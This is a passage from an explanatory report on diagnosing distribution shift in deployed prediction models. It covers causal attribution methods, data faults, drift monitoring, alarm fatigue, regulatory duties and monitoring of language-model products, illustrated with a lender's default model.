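where T runs over all sets of the other mechanisms and v(T) is the default rate when only the mechanisms in T are new. The charges always add up to the total change, and a charge can be negative if a new mechanism lowered the default rate. Twenty mechanisms have about a million combinations, so analysts use approximations for large graphs.

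Now suppose the lender had also recorded job cuts, U. The mechanisms are then P(U), P(X|U) and P(Y|X,U), and only P(U) has changed. Replacing P(U) raises the default rate by 16.4 points regardless of the order in which the mechanisms are replaced, and replacing the others has no effect on it. The method therefore correctly attributes all 16.4 points to P(U).

With real data, every estimated mechanism differs a little between two samples, so sampling noise alone would attribute a small part of the change to each one. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore first combine the old and new records, label each with its period, and test whether each variable still depends on the period once its parents are known. Among borrowers with a missed bill, the default rate differs between the periods (28.7% against 43.6%), so P(Y|X) has changed. The difference disappears among borrowers who also share the same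 employment situation, so P(Y|X,U) has not changed. If the test finds no dependence on the period, none of the change is attributed to that mechanism, and the analyst can estimate it from both samples together.

The share attributed to each mechanism also depends on what the analyst wants to explain. Budhathoki and colleagues show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new joint distributions splits into one term per mechanism, with no need to average over orders. For the lender, the terms are 0.087 for P(X) and 0.049 for P(Y|X). P(X) therefore accounts for nearly two-thirds of the divergence but less than a third of the rise in defaults.

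Budhathoki and colleagues simulated a target as the sum of several independent variables and shifted the averages of some of them. They then estimated how much each variable contributed to the change in the target, using the correct causal graph and two regression methods. Linear regression, which matched the way they had generated the data, gave estimates close to the true contributions with as few as 500 cases. A more flexible method based on decision trees did worse, and its errors grew with the size of the shift.

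The researchers also applied the method to 30,718 American census records from 1994, to explain why more men than women earned over $50,000. In their graph, education affects occupation, and both affect income. They attributed nearly all of the difference to P(occupation | education), and almost none to education itself or to P(income | education, occupation). The result for income is surprising, since it suggests that men and women with the same education and occupation were about equally likely to earn over $50,000. The researchers mention that women often have parenting and caring duties that affect their careers and earnings. These duties aren't in the graph, so the share attributed to occupation may include some of their effect.

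### Attributing a model's error

A large shift can be harmless to a model, so *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applies the same averaging to the model's average error instead of to the outcome. In the recession, the mean squared error of the lender's forecasts rises by 0.098. With only X and Y in the graph, the method attributes 0.024 of this rise to the change in P(X) and 0.074, or 75%, to the change in P(Y|X). WhyShift's division gave the same share.

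The calculation requires the model's error in combinations that never occurred, such as the new P(X) with the old P(Y|X). Zhang and colleagues estimate it by reweighting old cases. For each replaced mechanism, they divide a case's probability under the new mechanism by its probability under the old one, then multiply the resulting weights together. As in ordinary importance weighting, the weights come from classifiers that distinguish old cases from new ones. In an equal mix of old and new loans, the odds that a loan with a missed bill is new are again 5 to 3. Among loans with a missed bill that also defaulted, the odds are 2,180 to 860. Dividing the second odds by the first gives a weight of 1.52, which matches the rise in the default rate for loans with a missed bill from 28.7% to 43.6%.

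The lender can't do this until it has outcomes for some new loans. Like any reweighting method, this one also fails if the new data contain a combination that the old data lacked.

In the largest case study, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on data from hospitals in the American Midwest to predict deaths in intensive care, then tested it on data from the South. They had removed many older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew in advance that age was part of the difference. The mean squared error rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%, to the difference in ages. Adding more older Midwestern patients to the training data then reduced the performance loss by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on both regions together or on the few available Southern patients.

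The study shows that an attribution can lead to a useful repair. The amounts attributed to vital signs and other mechanisms are harder to judge because the correct amounts are unknown. They may also be imprecise, since the researchers used only 250 patients from the South. In a separate test with two variables, the correct amount attributed to P(Y|X) was 0.169, and the method's typical error was about 0.18 with 1,000 cases and about 0.04 with 50,000.

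Zhang and colleagues got better-controlled evidence from artificial photographs of faces. They changed between one and six of nine mechanisms, such as how often men wear lipstick, and tested a model that predicts a person's gender. When they changed one mechanism, the method always ranked it first. When they changed two, 72% of its top two choices were right, compared with 22% for random guessing. When they changed six, 91% of its top six were right, compared with 67% for random guessing. Some of the misses were reasonable, because the method should give a low score to a change that does not affect the model's accuracy.

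### When a hidden cause is missing from the graph

Zhang and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the causal graph and has recorded every variable in it. The lender's first attribution did not meet that assumption. The table lists the amounts attributed, in percentage points of the default rate, for five events from earlier sections.

| What happened | Change in default rate | Charged to P(X) | Charged to P(Y\|X) | Charges if the lender records job cuts |
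|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job cuts spread | +16.4 | +4.7 | +11.7 | +16.4 to P(U) |
| Job cuts spread, but affect only default | +14.6 | 0 | +14.6 | +14.6 to P(U) |
| Lender stops rescheduling loans | +7.1 | 0 | +7.1 | +7.1 to P(Y\|X,U) |
| Payment holiday during job cuts | −0.8 | −1.2 | +0.4 | −0.8 to P(X\|U) |
| Broker sends more people with missed bills | +4.1 | +4.1 | 0 | +3.1 to P(U), +1.0 to P(X\|U) |

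Attributing a change to P(Y|X) means that borrowers with the same recorded inputs now default at a different rate, but the mechanism for default may not have changed. The mechanism changed in the third row but not in the second, yet both rows have the same pattern of attributions. To tell them apart, the lender would need other evidence, such as the public register of planned redundancies, which would list more employers only in the second case.

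The 4.7 points attributed to P(X) also don't measure how many defaults the extra missed bills caused. One step of the calculation raises the share with a missed bill to 50% while keeping the old default rates, which gives an overall rate of 18.3%. But when a postal strike caused that many missed bills, the rate rose only to 15.3%, because most of the link between missed bills and default comes from job cuts. Subbaswamy and colleagues state informally that a shift in one conditional distribution represents a real change in the process only if the variables it conditions on are enough to adjust for confounding between the shifted variable and its effects. For example, an analyst who wants to know what happens when doctors order a test more often must include the patient information that doctors use to decide.

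When a cause is missing, the method can even find a harmful change that never happened, as it does with the payment holiday. The holiday lowered the default rate slightly, but the method splits this effect into a larger improvement in P(X) and a deterioration in P(Y|X) that partly offsets it.

In the broker's case, recording the hidden cause makes the diagnosis worse. The broker chose people with missed bills, so more of the lender's borrowers now work for employers that are cutting jobs. The method therefore attributes most of the change to P(U), even though no employer has changed its behaviour. It makes this mistake because the graph describes how borrowers come to default but not how people enter the lender's file.

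### When the graph itself is wrong

The lender could record job cuts and still draw the wrong arrows. If it leaves out the arrow from job cuts to default (U → X → Y), the method attributes 4.7 points to P(U) and 11.7 to P(Y|X), which is close to the result with no record of job cuts. If the lender keeps that arrow but reverses the one between job cuts and missed bills, the method attributes 4.7 points to P(X) and 11.7 to P(U|X). That would suggest that people began missing more bills for no recorded reason, and that missed bills became more likely to lead to job cuts.

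With only two variables and the arrow reversed, Y → X, the method attributes all 16.4 points to P(Y). It would do so whatever had changed, because default has no parents in this graph. The attributions add up to 16.4 points in every version of the graph, so a correct total is not evidence that the graph is right.

A wrong graph often makes more mechanisms appear to have changed than did. In the recession, one mechanism changes in the correct graph, but two change when the arrow between job cuts and missed bills points the wrong way. Zhang and colleagues found the same in a simulation where only P(Y|X) changed. With the correct graph, their method attributed none of the change to P(X), while with the reversed graph it divided the change between P(Y) and P(X|Y). They argue that such attributions may still be reasonable, only less concise. That seems too generous if someone will act on them,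 since a lender that blamed missed bills for job cuts would look for the problem in the wrong place. A short list of changes doesn't prove that the graph is correct either, as the broker's case shows.

In another simulation, the researchers ignored the graph and attributed the change to shifts in each variable's overall distribution. This method attributed much of the change to an input whose distribution had shifted only because its causes had.

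Budhathoki and colleagues leave open the effect of a wrong graph. They suggest combining expert knowledge with statistical tests to draw the graph, and running randomised experiments where possible. Later work still depends on this step, and *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) starts from a "correctly assumed causal graph". *ShapShift* (2026) mentions a method that only requires dividing the inputs into two groups. The analyst has less to specify, but dividing the recorded inputs can't reveal an unrecorded cause.

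The method also assumes that the graph stays the same when the mechanisms change. Barboza and colleagues simulated changes that add or remove arrows, including one where the outcome stopped affecting a later variable. A removed arrow causes little difficulty, because the new mechanism need not depend on every parent in the graph, but an added arrow is a problem unless the analyst drew it in advance.

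### Telling a real change from a data fault

Some shifts come from the software that prepares a model's inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates the process that produces the true values from the process that records them. Its main example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It can also fall because the software fails to match users to their listening records and enters zeros, even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

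Two existing methods for estimating accuracy without new outcomes each assume one of these explanations. Importance weighting treats the shift as a change in the population. Optimal transport, in the version tested here, pairs new cases with old ones and carries over the old outcomes, as if only the recorded values had changed. These are the average errors in estimating a subscriber model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

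| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More users with low activity | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match for half of users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption holds, but assuming no change gives a better estimate when the assumption fails or both changes happen together.

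The lender would face the same choice after the utility's feed failed and halved the recorded share of missed bills. If it used importance weighting, it would treat the new applicants as safer and estimate that the model's mean squared error had fallen from 0.113 to 0.093. The error would actually have risen to 0.119, because the model would give low forecasts to people whose missed bills were not recorded.

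Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the fault on old cases with known outcomes:

1. Use the software's logs to find out what went wrong and how often, for instance how many records failed to match.
2. Introduce the same fault into the old data.
3. Reweight the old cases to match the new population, using only inputs that the fault didn't affect.
4. Run the model on these altered cases and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

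The analyst estimates the benefit of repairing a fault by repeating the test with only that fault removed. The benefit can depend on the population. For the lender, repairing the feed would lower the error by 0.006 in normal times and by 0.026 in the recession.

The researchers tested the method on twelve TableShift tasks, the music service, trip durations and loans from LendingClub, an American lending company. They simulated missing values, out-of-date values, and changes in how the software calculates an input. These are the average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when values were missing:

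| Method | TableShift | Music subscribers | Loan default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Importance weighting | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Optimal transport | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Reproduce the fault only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Reproduce the fault and reweight | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Reproducing both changes gave the best estimate in each column, but the advantage on loans was small. When the researchers measured the loan model by F1 score instead, the estimate that assumed no change was better than the new method's. Accounting for the new population improved estimates of repair benefits more consistently, lowering their average error in every comparison.

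A twelve-week demonstration on the music data shows that the size of a fault is a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, a table of user profiles failed to match many users, but fixing it would hardly have helped. Correcting a changed list of payment types would have helped most. In week 9, the best repair was to correct the currency units, but a test that ignored the change in population estimated that this would do slight harm.

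The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The researchers had not caused this fall and don't know what did. Their reweighting assumes that outcomes and the remaining inputs relate to the inputs used for the weights in the same way as before, so it can miss a change in a hidden cause, as it would miss the lender's recession. In the main experiments, the researchers also assumed that someone had correctly identified every simulated fault. When they left some of four simultaneous faults unidentified, the estimates got worse but remained useful on average. They did not test the method with wrongly identified faults.

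Faults can also affect recorded outcomes, a case that Leest and colleagues leave for future work. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) includes one such change, in how hospitals mark up images, in a causal graph for models that outline structures in medical images. Its method can estimate how performance would change if the markup differed but the scanner settings stayed the same.

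### Changes in the world and changes in the model

Updating a model can also change its outputs when nothing outside it has changed. Suppose that during the recession the lender replaces its old forecasts of 28.7% and 8.0% with the correct 43.6% and 17.6%. Its average forecast rises from 14.2% to 30.6%. If the lender has kept a copy of the old model, it can run both models on both sets of applicants and measure all four averages directly. They are the same four figures as in the first table in this section, so the change in applicants accounts for 4.7 points of the rise and the update for 11.7.

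It is harder to tell which part changed when a model relies on another model's representations, the lists of numbers into which a neural network converts text or images. A supplier may update that network without keeping the old version available. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues studied classifiers that use such representations to detect unsafe content in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. Artificial changes equivalent to a rotation of about one degree reduced a classifier's AUC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, and it made 72% of its mistakes with high confidence, so a monitor based on confidence could miss the failure. A real update may not alter representations in the same way.

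*Causal Analysis of Representation Drift for Robust Deployment* treats the network that produces the representations as a variable in the causal graph. An analyst can then divide a change in the representations into a part due to the environment and a part due to an update to the network. This division requires assumptions about what the data can identify, but it doesn't require the old and new representations of the same cases, so the method can be used when the old network is gone. After several updates, the amount attributed to each depends on the order in which the analyst considers them, so the paper again averages over orders, as with the Shapley value.

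## How organisations monitor deployed models

A lender with one model can investigate every alarm by hand, but an organisation with dozens of models must decide in advance what to compare, what counts as an alarm and who has to act on it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources on this work and divided it into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. Software does most of the detecting and notifying, while people still do most of the defining and analysing.

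### Choosing a reference and a window

A monitor compares new cases with a set of old ones, called the reference. According to Leest and colleagues, the reference is usually either test data held back from training or data from an earlier period when the model performed acceptably. Analysts divide the new data into windows, such as days or weeks, and compare each with the reference.

A reference that moves forward in time can hide a slow change. Suppose job cuts spread, and the share of applicants with a missed bill rises by one percentage point a month, from 30% to 50%. If the lender compares each month with the one before, the population stability index (PSI) never exceeds 0.0005. If it compares each month with the original file, the PSI reaches 0.17. A fixed reference, however, keeps triggering alarms about a change the lender has already dealt with. If missed bills rise every January,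 the lender also needs a reference from the same season.

The length of the window affects the number of false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a census dataset with 14 inputs. Each day's cases came at random from the reference data, so every alarm was false. These are the average numbers of days with an alarm, using a PSI threshold of 0.2 and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test:

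| Cases per day | PSI | KS test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

On these figures, a lender with 50 applicants a day would get a false alarm from PSI every day if it checked daily. Checking once a week would produce hardly any false alarms, but could delay the detection of a real shift by up to a week.

Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables give identical numbers with and without it. Without a correction, testing 14 independent inputs at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about half of all days. The KS figures are much lower, so the supposedly uncorrected tests may already have included a correction.

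### What teams record and who looks at it

At a minimum, the lender should store each applicant's inputs as the model received them, the forecast, the model version, the decision and, later, the outcome. With these records it can recheck calibration, run an old version on new applicants, and see whether an alarm followed a software update. It should also store what the public register of planned redundancies shows about each applicant's employer, even if the model doesn't use this information.

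In practice, organisations' records are less complete. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 people who work on deployed models in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. The table shows how many groups described systematically recording each kind of information.

| Information | Groups (of 7) |
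|---|---|
| Summaries of the model's predictions | 6 |
| Summaries of the inputs the model received | 5 |
| Decisions based on the predictions | 4 |
| Results such as customer satisfaction or prevented losses | 4 |
| A map of how data flow into the model's inputs | 2 |
| An expected range for how often the outcome occurs | 2 |

The researchers' framework also had a category for unobserved influences, such as customer trends, but the teams didn't systematically record any of these. To explain a shift, people mostly asked analysts and other experts whether there had been an event such as a holiday or a sales campaign. Two groups described making predictions for some customers without acting on them, to learn what happens without the model's influence. Two others couldn't do this because of regulation or the risk to the business.

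Data engineers usually check the tables that supply a model, machine-learning teams watch its predictions, and business analysts watch the final decisions. Faults that span these areas can take a long time to find. One team spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the software that imported its data. Another took several months to notice that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data. A practitioner from the same group said that it relied on other staff to report odd results.

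A lender should decide who receives each alarm. Engineers can deal with a sudden increase in blank records. A gap between forecast and actual defaults should go to the people who built the model and to someone with the authority to stop using it.

### Choosing a response

The right response depends on what the investigation finds:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The utility's data feed has failed | Repair the feed, and meanwhile use a model that doesn't need it |
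| A new version of the model performs worse than the last | Roll back to the last version |
| A broker sends riskier applicants, but the probabilities are still right | Keep the model and review how much to lend |
| Job cuts have spread, and enough new loans have matured | Retrain the model |
| Employers have closed, and the lender has no similar loans on file | Withdraw the model from automatic decisions and have staff review applications |

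Rolling back to an earlier model would not help in the recession, because the earlier versions were also trained on loans made before it. Naveed and colleagues recommend that researchers develop a catalogue that matches causes with responses. The automated responses in their sources were mainly retraining and, for generative AI, blocking unacceptable output.

Retraining on recent data works when the new conditions last. Suppose the lender makes all its loans in January, knows the outcomes by December, and then refits its model to that year's loans alone. It approves anyone with a forecast below 15%. Job cuts affected 20% of borrowers before the first year and affect 60% in a recession. These are the forecasts and actual default rates for people without a missed bill:

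| Year | Lasting recession: forecast | Lasting recession: actual | Recession every second year: forecast | Recession every second year: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 17.6% | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| 4 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 8.0% |

If the recession lasts, the lender makes one year of unexpectedly bad loans and then has the right rates. If a recession comes every second year, the retrained model is always a year out of date, so the lender approves these borrowers in every recession and refuses them in every recovery. The retrained model's mean squared error over all applicants averages 0.169, compared with 0.162 for a model that is never retrained.

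The example assumes that the lender makes a few random loans to people it would normally refuse. Without them, the lender would make no loans in the second year, because both of the model's forecasts would be above 15%, and it would never learn about the recovery.

More frequent retraining would shorten the delay only slightly, because most of the delay comes from waiting for loans to mature. The lender would do better to keep the model versions fitted to each set of conditions and use the register to choose between them, since the register records this year's job cuts before anyone defaults.

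### Evidence from live use

Few published studies measure how well monitoring works in live use. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool:

| Evaluation | Academic publications | Preprints, vendors' websites and other sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or under controlled conditions | 13 | 11 | 24 |
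| In live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Most of the 45 sources without an evaluation are vendors' websites, which make up 39 of the 94 sources overall. Of the academic publications that present an approach or tool, a third tested it in live production. The review excluded methods with no evidence of use outside a benchmark or simulation, so these proportions don't describe monitoring research as a whole. They are still relevant to a lender buying a tool, which will usually have only the vendor's claim that it works.

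Only two of the 94 sources describe monitoring for concept drift, while input drift is among the most common things to monitor. A tool sold as detecting drift is therefore likely to miss a recession that affects default rates but not the model's inputs.

Fifteen sources mention problems with thresholds and the quality of alarms. Naveed and colleagues conclude that adding monitors, or making them more sensitive, often creates more manual work without improving the response. They suggest setting provisional thresholds from past data and testing them on a later period. Staff should also check a sample of cases that raised no alarm, because reviewing only the alarms can't reveal failures the monitor missed.

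The most frequently mentioned problem is finding which part of a system caused a failure (31 sources), and few of the approaches help with that. Thirty sources mention unclear responsibilities or missing skills, which better detection can't fix.

### Alarm fatigue

*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) is based on interviews with 18 engineers, who brought up false alarms more than any other difficulty. Engineers typically had to respond to alarms during shifts of 7 or 14 days. Some teams silenced alarms that went off too often, and so risked missing real losses of performance. One engineer described a second model that managed the alarms. Its output could show, for example, that an alarm had gone off about 1,000 times and that staff had ignored it 45% of the time. That figure comes from one engineer's account of one company, so it can't show how common the problem is.

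For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries and found that 77% monitored their deployed systems. About 40% said that finding and fixing a problem takes three days or more, but the problems included slow responses and overloaded servers as well as wrong predictions. Only 34% answered the question about difficulties with monitoring. Extra work and cost made up 40% of the difficulties they described. That category included alarm fatigue, so the survey gives no separate figure for it.

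One team in the focus groups reduced false alarms by acting only when several signals changed together, such as more blank values in an input and a shift in the predictions. A practitioner quoted by Leest and colleagues found the combined signal much cleaner. The rule works well for detecting broken data feeds, but it could make a lender ignore a change in a hidden cause. When job cuts affect only default, the register lists more employers but the inputs and forecasts stay the same, so the lender would not see a second signal until borrowers defaulted.

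Staff must also divide their attention between drift alarms and warnings about security, fairness and data quality. According to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), they may then struggle to tell a failed data pipeline from a real change in the population.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the most explicit monitoring duties. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must use these data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy. Organisations that use such a system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. The Act classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so these duties will cover a European lender's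 model for predicting loan defaults, but they do not apply yet.

Article 20 of the Act also requires a provider to investigate causes immediately, but only when it learns that its system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A lender whose forecasts were too low in a recession might lose a lot of money without creating such a risk.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies mainly on rules that apply to all medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to determine the causes when a product fails to meet its requirements. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommended plans for monitoring the performance of AI devices after sale, but FDA guidance is not binding.

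The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates to a device, such as retraining its model, and the tests that each update must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. A hospital model could then be adapted to new patients more quickly, but the tests would protect those patients only if the test data reflected current conditions.

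In April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on models, which dated from 2011. The new guidance, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, describes the approach as risk-based in *Model Risk Management* (2026). An outline in the consultancy Management Solutions' summary, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), lists a section on validation and monitoring.

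The 2011 guidance came closest to covering hidden causes. When a model's errors were unexpectedly large or frequent, banks were supposed to find out whether the cause was a missing important factor, another design fault, or chance. Job cuts would have been such a missing factor. The guidance no longer applies, and it applied only to supervised banks, not to other lenders.

The European and medical-device rules require companies to investigate the causes of certain failures, while their routine monitoring covers performance and safety. Neither set of rules requires a company to list the unrecorded causes that its model depends on, or to watch for changes in them.

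### Products built on language models

Companies that build products on a language model often depend on a supplier's system and, unlike a lender that fits its own model, may not know when the model changes. One participant in the survey by Naveed and colleagues named unreliable external models as the main reason for poor responses from generative AI.

Suppose the lender uses a supplier's language model to sort customers' messages and flag those that mention financial hardship. The share of flagged messages rises from 10% to 15%. More customers may be in trouble, but the share could also have risen because the lender reworded the prompt (its written instruction to the model) or the supplier updated the model. Customers may also have learned that mentioning hardship gets them a faster reply.

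The lender can rule out some of these explanations by running a fixed set of old, staff-labelled messages through the product every day. If the flags on these messages change, the prompt or the model has probably changed, and a log of prompt versions can show which. If the flags stay the same, the new messages probably differ from the old ones. A language model can give different answers to the same message, so the lender should run each message several times to measure this variation.

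This test can't distinguish real hardship from a change in how customers write to the lender. To do so, the lender would have to check whether the flagged customers later missed payments. The test could also give false reassurance if the lender changed its definition of hardship, because the product might still match the outdated labels.

Many products generate whole replies, which have no single correct wording, so developers often use a second language model to judge them. That judge can change too. Suppose it flags 90% of bad replies and 10% of good ones. If 5% of replies are bad, it flags 14% of all replies. An update then makes it flag 15% of good replies, and the share flagged rises to 18.75%. An analyst who used the old error rates would conclude that 10.9% of replies were now bad, more than double the true share. Developers therefore need people to check a sample of replies whenever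 the judge changes.

Some products carry out several steps, such as searching customers' files and then sending an email. Developers need a record of every step, because the final answer can look acceptable even when an earlier action was unsafe.

The evidence on these methods is especially thin. Of the 50 sources on generative AI in the review by Naveed and colleagues, 46 came from outside academic publications and 33 were vendors' websites. One vendor reports that its software has monitored more than 10 billion model outputs. This is evidence that the software is widely used, but not that its alarms are correct. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* points out that using language models as judges also makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a decision.

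The new US bank guidance doesn't fill this gap. According to another consultancy's summary, Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, it explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models. At a large American bank, it would therefore cover the model that predicts default but probably not the one that processes customers' messages about losing their jobs.
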